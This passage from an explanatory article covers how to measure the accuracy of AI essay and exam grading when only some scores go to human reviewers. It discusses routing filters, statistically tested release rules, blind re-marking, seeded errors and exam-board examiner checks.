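The single model saved more time partly because it often repeated the same wrong score, and the software released those scores. The pooled models disagreed more often, so more of the mistakes went to a person. Repeated errors may also be why the Brussels team found no reliable threshold when they ran GPT-5.1 five times on each answer.

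The human review in this study was simulated. When SURE flagged an answer, the researchers replaced the AI's score with one that a human grader had already given without seeing it, so anchoring played no part. The same graders' marks also determined which scores counted as correct, so the replacement scores were likely to match. Both choices probably make SURE look better than it would in a school.

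Korthals and colleagues later repeated the test with GPT-5, a much stronger model, which scored each answer seven times. Without review, 78% of its course grades fell within the human range. With SURE, the share rose to 87%, and people still had about 93% less marking to do. Pooling GPT-5 with two weaker models raised the share to 96% but reduced the time saved to about 40%. Much of that improvement came from having people mark more of the answers. The researchers suggest that strong models may eventually need no human review for this kind of work.

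### Stricter filters and full-credit scores

Netresearch's *When AI Grading Should Hold Back* describes a study by the company's own research team. Eight models marked 1,056 short answers to nine questions from an undergraduate course on Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code. When the researchers accepted only high-confidence scores, 80.0% of answers needed no human decision, and 94.0% of those scores agreed with the human mark. When they required all eight models to agree, agreement with the human mark rose to 97.8%, but only 61.0% of answers qualified.

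The first rule releases about 845 of the 1,056 scores, of which about 51 disagree with the human mark. The stricter rule releases about 644, of which about 14 disagree. People would have to mark about 200 more answers to prevent 37 disagreements, which could be worthwhile for a final exam but excessive for a practice quiz. The article doesn't give the agreement rate for all 1,056 answers, so it isn't clear how much either rule improved on releasing every score.

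*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) tests filters that don't require repeated scoring. OpenAI's o4-mini marked the exams of 296 students at ETH Zurich. Each exam had 46 parts worth 60 points in total. Teaching assistants marked the same exams separately, and students received only the assistants' marks.

Earlier studies suggested that AI marks right answers as wrong more often than it marks wrong answers as right. One filter therefore accepts high scores and sends low ones to a person. The researchers advise instructors who want near-perfect agreement to accept only full-credit scores, though they expect most to choose a lower threshold, such as half credit.

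| AI scores accepted | Share of all scores | Below the assistant's mark | Above the assistant's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 24% | 14% |
| Half credit or more | 47% | 11% | 25% |
| Full credit only | 27% | 0% | 20% |

The 0% is true by definition, because a full-credit score can't be too low. One in five of the full-credit scores was too high, by an average of about 0.6 points, and the average part was worth only 1.3 points. For example, the AI gave full credit for a chemical equation whose charges didn't balance. The filter protects students from losing marks unfairly, which is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't reliably identify accurate scores.

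The evidence for near-perfect agreement comes from students' totals on the accepted parts, where the human totals explained about 98% of the variation in the AI's. But under the full-credit rule, both totals depend heavily on how many of a student's parts the AI accepted, so they would correlate strongly even if many individual scores were too generous.

A second filter estimated each student's ability and each part's difficulty, then flagged scores that were surprising for that student. It accepted 85% of scores, but the share of these that exactly matched the assistant's mark was 64%, the same as without a filter. It can easily miss a plausible error, such as full credit for a strong student's wrong answer.

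Sorting by type of question looks more useful. The AI matched the assistant exactly on 80% of answers to the one long written question, but on 33% of answers to the question that required drawing on a graph. Cvengros and Kortemeyer recommend starting AI grading with written answers and chemical equations and leaving graphical work to people.

### What routing does to the approval rate

Suppose an AI scores 1,000 essays. The software releases 800 of the scores without review, and teachers review the other 200 and approve 160. The approval rate among reviewed scores is 80%, but a vendor that counts the 800 unreviewed scores as approved can report 96%.

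Neither approval rate, 80% or 96%, measures errors among the 800 scores that no teacher saw. If 1% of those scores are wrong, students receive eight wrong marks, and if 10% are wrong they receive 80, but both approval rates stay the same.

Routing can also lower the approval rate even if the AI and the teachers stay the same. Suppose that before the school introduced routing, teachers reviewed all 1,000 scores. They approved 760 (95%) of the 800 that the software would now release and 160 of the 200 harder ones, for an overall rate of 92%. With routing, they review only the harder 200, and the approval rate falls to 80%.

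A better filter would lower the approval rate further. If the filter sent teachers every wrong score and no others, and they corrected them all, the approval rate would be zero and every released score would be correct. A school therefore can't compare approval rates from before and after it changes the filter's threshold.

The detection rate also depends on the filter. If the filter sends 60% of the wrong scores to teachers and they catch 70% of those, the whole system catches only 42% of the errors, while testing the teachers alone would give 70%. However, errors are more common among the scores that teachers see, so teachers may notice them more easily if the low-prevalence effect applies to grading.

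### Confident mistakes

The main weakness of selective review is that a model can be confident and wrong. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, measured how often this happens with questions about companies' financial reports. One model answered each question, and a stronger model scored the answer from 0 to 1 and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds.

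They tested rules that released an answer once it had scored at least 0.90, or at least 0.95, several rounds in a row. These rules released 77% to 87% of the answers, and 5.7% to 8.2% of those were wrong. Requiring five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 gave the lowest error rate. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores eliminated the errors but released only 1.3% of the answers.

These were financial questions, so the rates don't transfer directly to grading, but models can also agree on wrong grades. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found high agreement among models grading programming work, but low agreement between the models and people. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of 180 reports by graduate students, combining Grok's and GPT's scores in simple ways did not bring the results closer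 to human scores. Pooling models can help when the work they disagree on goes to a person, as in SURE, but it can't reveal an error that all the models share, such as the tendency Corsi and colleagues found to pull psychology marks towards the middle.

A badly chosen prompt can produce very consistent errors. The strict prompt that Habibullah and colleagues tried made one model, Mistral-Small-24B, give 99% of exams a total of zero. Scoring each of those exams 20 times would probably have produced zero nearly every time, so a filter like SURE would have released almost all of those scores.

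### Using expert evaluations to limit released errors

Cho and Sun propose testing a release rule against expert judgements before anyone relies on it. An organisation first chooses the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, and how confident it wants to be of staying below that rate. It then runs the AI on pilot tasks, and experts judge the answers that the candidate rules would have released.

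Each rule combines a minimum score with a maximum number of rounds. For each one, the method asks how likely the experts would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit:

p = probability of B or fewer errors in R released answers, if the error rate is α

Here α is the highest acceptable error rate, R is the number of released answers that experts judged, and B is the number they found wrong. A small p is evidence that the rule is safe. Testing more rules makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method requires stronger evidence as the number of rules grows. Among the rules that pass, it chooses the one that appears to release the most answers. If none pass, every task goes to a person.

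Suppose a school is testing only one rule, accepts an error rate of up to 5%, and wants 90% confidence that the rule meets that limit. The rule passes if examiners find no errors in 45 released scores, or no more than one error in 77.

In the financial case, Cho and Sun used the same 5% limit and 90% confidence. They tested 30 rules and used corrected benchmark answers in place of live expert judgements. The method automated an average of 2.50% of new questions with 1,000 evaluations and 24.17% with 5,000. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

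Those two results differ because of the number of evaluations, not because the AI improved. The researchers repeated the procedure 30 times for each number. With 1,000 evaluations, no rule passed in 27 of the repetitions, so people had to answer everything. In the other three, the method chose a rule that released 25% of the answers. With 5,000 evaluations, it chose that same rule in 29 of the 30 repetitions. The rule was safe in both cases, but 1,000 evaluations usually didn't provide enough evidence to approve it.

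The 1.20% is also less precise than it looks. All the repetitions used the same 1,000 test questions. The rule released 250 of them, so the figure represents three wrong answers.

A rule needs far more evidence when its true error rate is close to the limit. In a simulation, reliably reaching the target level of automation took 600 evaluations when the true error rate was five percentage points below the limit, and 16,300 when it was one point below. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this kind of increase, even with unlimited runs of the AI, because those runs don't show which answers an expert would reject.

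If each evaluation takes as long as doing the task, 5,000 evaluations save time only after about 21,000 further questions. They could be worthwhile for a large exam board, especially as examiners would have to mark the pilot scripts anyway, but not for a teacher with 200 essays.

### What grading would have to satisfy

Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if the pilot tasks are independent and come from the same population as the later ones. Five criterion scores from one essay are not independent, because one misreading of the essay may make all five wrong, so a school could treat each essay as one task. It would also need a new pilot when it moved from essays about town planning to essays about poetry, or from first-year students to final-year ones.

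The AI and the release rule must also stay fixed. In Netresearch's Git study, changes to the prompt's wording shifted the balance between passing wrong answers and failing correct ones. Grading can shift even when nobody edits the prompt. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* found that a continuous interaction history moved the models' grading away from the experts'. A school should therefore start a new conversation for each essay, and it can randomly audit released scores to check for later changes.

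The method treats the expert's judgement as the truth, which is a strong assumption for essays. The school must first choose a tolerance, and the examiners should then mark the pilot essays without seeing the AI's scores. If they instead reviewed the AI's scores, caught half of the errors and never rejected a correct score, a rule that passed a 5% limit could have a true error rate of up to 10%.

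Even a valid guarantee covers only the average over all released scores. Suppose 30 of 1,000 released scores are wrong, an error rate of 3%. If 25 of those errors are among 100 essays that argue through a story, a quarter of those students receive a wrong mark. The filter may also send some groups' work to a person more often than others'. Korthals and colleagues saw no obvious pattern of this kind in their data, but they note that research on the question is mixed. A school could check for both problems by comparing error rates and release rates across groups of students and types of answer.

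## Tests that show whether the review works

To find out how many wrong scores its reviewers let through, a school needs marks that don't depend on their approvals. It can have people mark a sample of essays blind, or place scores it knows are wrong among the real ones.

Suppose teachers review 1,000 AI scores, approve 960 and change 40, an approval rate of 96%. The school could then run three tests:

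| Test | What it estimates | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Mark 200 approved essays blind | Residual error | 400 blind marks, two per essay |
| Mark the 40 changed essays blind | Whether the changes were right | 80 blind marks |
| Mix 50 seeded errors into the reviews | Detection rate | 50 extra reviews, plus agreeing the right mark for each seed |

### Blind marking of approved scores

The school draws 200 of the 960 approved essays at random. Two experienced teachers mark each one blind, then discuss any differences and agree on a mark. If 12 approved scores fall outside the tolerance, the residual error is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 10%. That would mean between 33 and 98 of the 960 approved scores are wrong.

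This test measures the errors that reach students, but marking all 200 essays twice takes about 67 hours at ten minutes an essay. The school could save nearly half of that time by using the second teacher only when the first teacher's mark differs from the approved score. It would then miss any wrong score that the first teacher agreed with.

Checking approved scores against a single blind marker can make them look worse than they are. If every approved score were right but the marker was outside the tolerance on 5% of essays, the residual error would appear to be 5%. Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) shows the value of a second marker. In that study, 32 examiners re-marked 280 exam scripts whose results schools had challenged. The researchers estimated the right mark for each script by averaging several examiners' blind marks. The original marks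 were within two marks of this estimate on 74% of scripts. When two examiners marked blind and then resolved their differences, the result was within two marks on 86%.

A review by one examiner who could see the original mark was more accurate overall than a single blind re-mark. Such a reviewer can draw on two people's judgement, which may well give the student a better result, but agreement with a visible mark is weak evidence that the mark was right.

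A school that releases some scores without review should sample those too, and report their error rate separately.

### Blind marking of changed scores

Teachers changed only 40 scores, so the school can have all of those essays marked blind, which takes about 13 hours. It should mix them with essays whose scores teachers approved, so that the markers don't know which are which.

Suppose the blind marks show that the AI was wrong on 32 of the 40 essays and right on the other eight. The teachers corrected 28 of the 32 errors and replaced the other four with a different wrong mark. The sample of approved scores suggests that the teachers approved another 58 errors, so the AI made about 90. The teachers detected about 36% of the errors (32 of 90) and changed 0.9% of the correct scores (8 of 910).

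Together, the two blind audits can estimate the error rate, the detection rate and the false rejection rate. However, the estimated detection rate is imprecise because the sample of approved scores contained only 12 errors. The true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 49%.

The school should also count raised and lowered marks separately. For one exam in the Ofqual study, reviewers lowered 23% of marks when schools originally challenged them. When examiners reviewed the same scripts for the study, with no student's result at stake, they lowered 38%. Ofqual suggests that reviewers may be reluctant to take marks away from real students, though the examiners may also have become stricter. Teachers with the same reluctance would correct an AI's harsh scores more often than its generous ones.

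### How exam boards check their examiners

Exam boards in England test their examiners while marking is under way. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes seeding, the method most boards use for on-screen marking. Before marking starts, senior examiners choose some student responses and agree on a mark for each. The board then mixes these "seeds" at random into the examiners' work without their knowledge. An examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop and retrain, and the board may check and correct their earlier marking.

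Seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's marking, according to *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016). *Quality of marking* (Bimpeh, Hack and colleagues, 2019) reports that examiners for one board, AQA, marked about 12 million seeded responses in 2018.

Whether seeding catches poor examiners depends heavily on the number of seeds and the rule for stopping someone. Pinot de Moira (2010), in *Identifying Errant Markers*, simulated examiners who each marked 500 answers to an English essay question worth 27 marks. About 7% of their marks were more than six marks away from a senior examiner's. The rule was to flag an examiner who missed by that much on three seeds:

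| Seeds per examiner | Errant examiners flagged after three misses | Errant examiners flagged after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (10% of answers) | 73% | 100% |
| 25 (5%) | 15% | 91% |
| 10 (2%) | 0% | 46% |

With 25 seeds, these examiners would average fewer than two misses of more than six marks, so they seldom reached three. Flagging examiners after one miss works much better, but a board would also stop more good examiners.

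Bimpeh and colleagues calculated how many seeds a board needs to detect marking errors. For a question worth 21 to 30 marks with a tolerance of four marks, each examiner has to mark 32 to 65 seeds for 80% assurance and 74 to 150 for 99%. When they checked ten examiners' work on six questions, 12 of the 60 combinations of examiner and question had too few seeds for even 80% assurance.

Seeding identifies examiners who need help, but it does little to correct marks directly, because most of an examiner's answers are not seeds. Pinot de Moira concludes that any improvement must come from what the board does next, such as retraining. Passing the checks is also weak evidence of the quality of the final marks. In Ofqual's *How we work to ensure the best quality of marking* (2014), the chief regulator reports that fewer than 2% of examiners received the lowest rating in live checks, but cautions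 that this figure describes the markers rather than the marking, partly because boards re-mark the work of examiners who fail.

Seeds can also be used to estimate how often students get the grade that senior examiners' marks would have given. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira did this with data from summer 2017 in an update to *Marking consistency metrics*. The estimated chance of getting that grade ranged from 96% for one mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. The chance of being within one grade of it was above 95% for every qualification. This test is strict because it allows only one right mark for each answer, but the results still show that human marking is imperfect even with constant checks.

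### Seeding wrong AI scores

To test how well a teacher reviews AI scores, a school has to show the teacher a wrong score with its explanation, exactly as in an ordinary review, and record whether the teacher changes the score. An exam board's seed tests marking instead, because the examiner doesn't see a mark first.

Suppose the school mixes 50 seeded errors into the 1,000 real scores and its reviewers catch 20. The detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The override rate on the real scores is 4%. If reviewers never change a correct score (f = 0), the correction formula gives:

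error rate = 4% ÷ 40% = 10%

The estimated error rate ranges from about 7% to 14% across the confidence interval for the detection rate. The implied residual error is about 6%, with a range of 4% to 11% across the same interval, which is consistent with the 6% from the blind sample. If the school instead uses the 0.9% false rejection rate from its audit of changed scores, the estimated error rate falls to about 8%.

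Seeds are a poor way to measure the false rejection rate when it is low. If the school added 50 scores it knows are correct and reviewers changed none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3 ÷ n rule, which is more than the whole override rate. Blind marking the 40 changed scores gives a better estimate with less work.

The detection rate for seeded errors applies to real errors only if both are about equally hard to spot. If someone creates a seed by changing a 5 to a 9 but leaves the comment about poor organisation, a teacher could notice the mismatch without reading the essay. It is better to use the model's own mistakes from trial scoring or earlier blind audits, with the explanations it gave. The seeds should include small and large errors, and scores that are too high as well as too low.

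Rhead and colleagues describe several ways in which exam-board seeds can mislead:

- **Easy seeds** make marking look better than it is. Examiners might all agree on a blank answer, for example.
- **Too many difficult seeds** make ordinary marking look worse than it is.
- **Removing seeds that examiners often get wrong** raises the results without improving the marking, Rhead and colleagues warn.
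- **Reusing seeds** lets examiners remember the right mark, especially if they received feedback on it.
- **A wrong "definitive" mark** counts good marking as an error. Rhead and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when most examiners give a seed some other mark.

Seeds can also raise the catch rate they are meant to measure, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If only 1% of the AI's real scores are wrong, adding 50 errors to 1,000 scores makes errors nearly six times as common, so reviewers may catch a larger share than usual. The school can reduce this effect by spreading the seeds over a longer period.

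A blind sample is a good check on whether the seeds are realistic. If the sample showed a residual error of 15% instead of 6%, the reviewers would be catching only about 22% of real errors, assuming all 40 changes were right. A 40% detection rate on the seeds would then suggest that the seeds were too easy to spot.

The school must remove the seeded scores before it releases grades. Reviewers in this example approved 30 of the 50, so 30 students could receive marks that the school knew were wrong. Exam boards avoid this by giving students the mark the senior examiners agreed on, regardless of the mark given by the examiner being tested. A school can do the same by storing the right mark and comment before the test and releasing those. It could also use essays from earlier years, which removes the risk to current students but may make the seeds easier to recognise.

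Seeds should also stay out of the approval rate and any training data. Including them here would lower the approval rate from 96% to 94.3% without any change in the AI's real scores.

### An audit of human reviewers outside grading

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) reports what happened when a company audited its reviewers for months. Luo and Gao work at Meta. The reviewers and an AI judge both assessed conversations in which AI agents answered customers for businesses, which is a different task from grading. Auditors checked the assessments from both the reviewers and the AI judge.

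The audit scored people and the AI judge on the same scale:

net detection rate = true positive rate − false positive rate

When the reviewer is looking for errors, this is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, or d − f. A perfect reviewer gets 1. A reviewer who changes every score catches every error but still gets 0, as does one who approves everything. The teachers in the school example would get about 0.39.

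The AI judge had been in use for more than a year before anyone audited it this way, and people had been making up for its weaknesses. Its first score for detecting failures that were the agent's fault was −0.022, no better than chance, although every measure of its separate parts had looked acceptable.

Over the next four and a half months, the human reviewers' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16 on four measures, and the AI judge's rose by 0.17 to 0.55. Both then levelled off for ten weeks. The study can't show what caused the gains, because the guidelines, the reviewers' training, the AI judge and the audited sample all changed during that time. The results also come from one agent in one market.

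The audit then stopped being useful for measuring people, because their labels no longer disagreed with the auditors'. Luo and Gao call the human score at that point "unmeasurable rather than perfect" and say nobody should report it. If a school's blind audit suddenly finds no errors, the school should check that the markers really can't see the approved scores before trusting the result.

### Review time, edits and appeals

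Schools can collect some evidence without extra marking, such as review times, but it is much weaker. A teacher who approves a 600-word essay four seconds after opening it has not read it. A review time of four minutes doesn't show that the teacher checked the grade carefully, because they may have spent most of that time answering emails.

Edits are also limited evidence, because a teacher who rewrites part of the AI's comment has probably read the comment but not necessarily the essay. These records are most useful for choosing which reviews to check more closely. For example, the school could blind mark extra essays from reviewers with very short review times, as long as it keeps those essays separate from the random sample.

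Appeals depend on who has a reason to complain. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) reports that schools challenged 4.6% of the grades awarded in England in summer 2025, and that exam boards changed 1.1% of all grades. The appeals data can't show whether the share of original grades that were wrong is closer to 1.1%, which assumes every unchallenged grade was right, or to about 24%, which assumes unchallenged grades were wrong as often as challenged ones.

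Challenges also cluster where a higher grade would help most. A quarter of the challenged GCSE grades were a 3, just below the grade 4 that students often need for further study. Boards raised about 24% of all challenged GCSE grades and lowered fewer than 0.1%. Like student complaints, these challenges seldom reveal marks that were too high.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean the original mark was wrong. In 2014, more than 80% of mark changes after reviews were within the original marking tolerance, according to Ofqual's study of re-marking. In many of those cases, the reviewer may have replaced one defensible mark with another.

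### What to publish beside an approval rate

A school or vendor that publishes an approval rate should publish the results of these tests with it. For the school in this section, with some invented details added, the report might look like this:

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Approval rate and its denominator | 96% of 1,000 total marks, all opened by a teacher |
| Detection rate | 40%, from 20 of 50 seeded errors (95% interval 28% to 54%) |
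| False rejection rate | 0.9%, estimated from both blind audits |
| Residual error | 6%, from 12 of 200 approved scores marked blind (95% interval 3.5% to 10%), with a tolerance of one mark |
| Size and direction of errors | Nine approved scores too high and three too low, by two or three marks out of ten |
| Results by student group | Wrong scores for 5 of 40 students learning English as an additional language, and 7 of 160 others |
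| Trend for each reviewer | This term, five reviewers caught 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 of their ten seeds; results from earlier terms alongside |

The report should also name the model version, the subject and the dates, because the results may not apply to another model or another kind of work.

The residual error is 12.5% for students learning English as an additional language and 4.4% for the others, but with so few essays the gap could be due to chance. The school should blind mark more essays from the smaller group before concluding that the system treats those students worse.

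Results for individual reviewers need even more caution. If all five reviewers had a true catch rate of 40%, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them would catch no more than one of ten seeded errors. A school should therefore combine results from several terms, and it can publish them without names.

For code review, Yu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside data on defects that appeared later. For a teacher, the equivalent of those defects would be the errors that blind marking found in scores the teacher had approved. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second check when one person approves a long run of work. The run has to be long enough that it is unlikely to happen by chance, since a teacher who changes 4% of scores at random has a 13% chance of approving any given 50 scores in a row.
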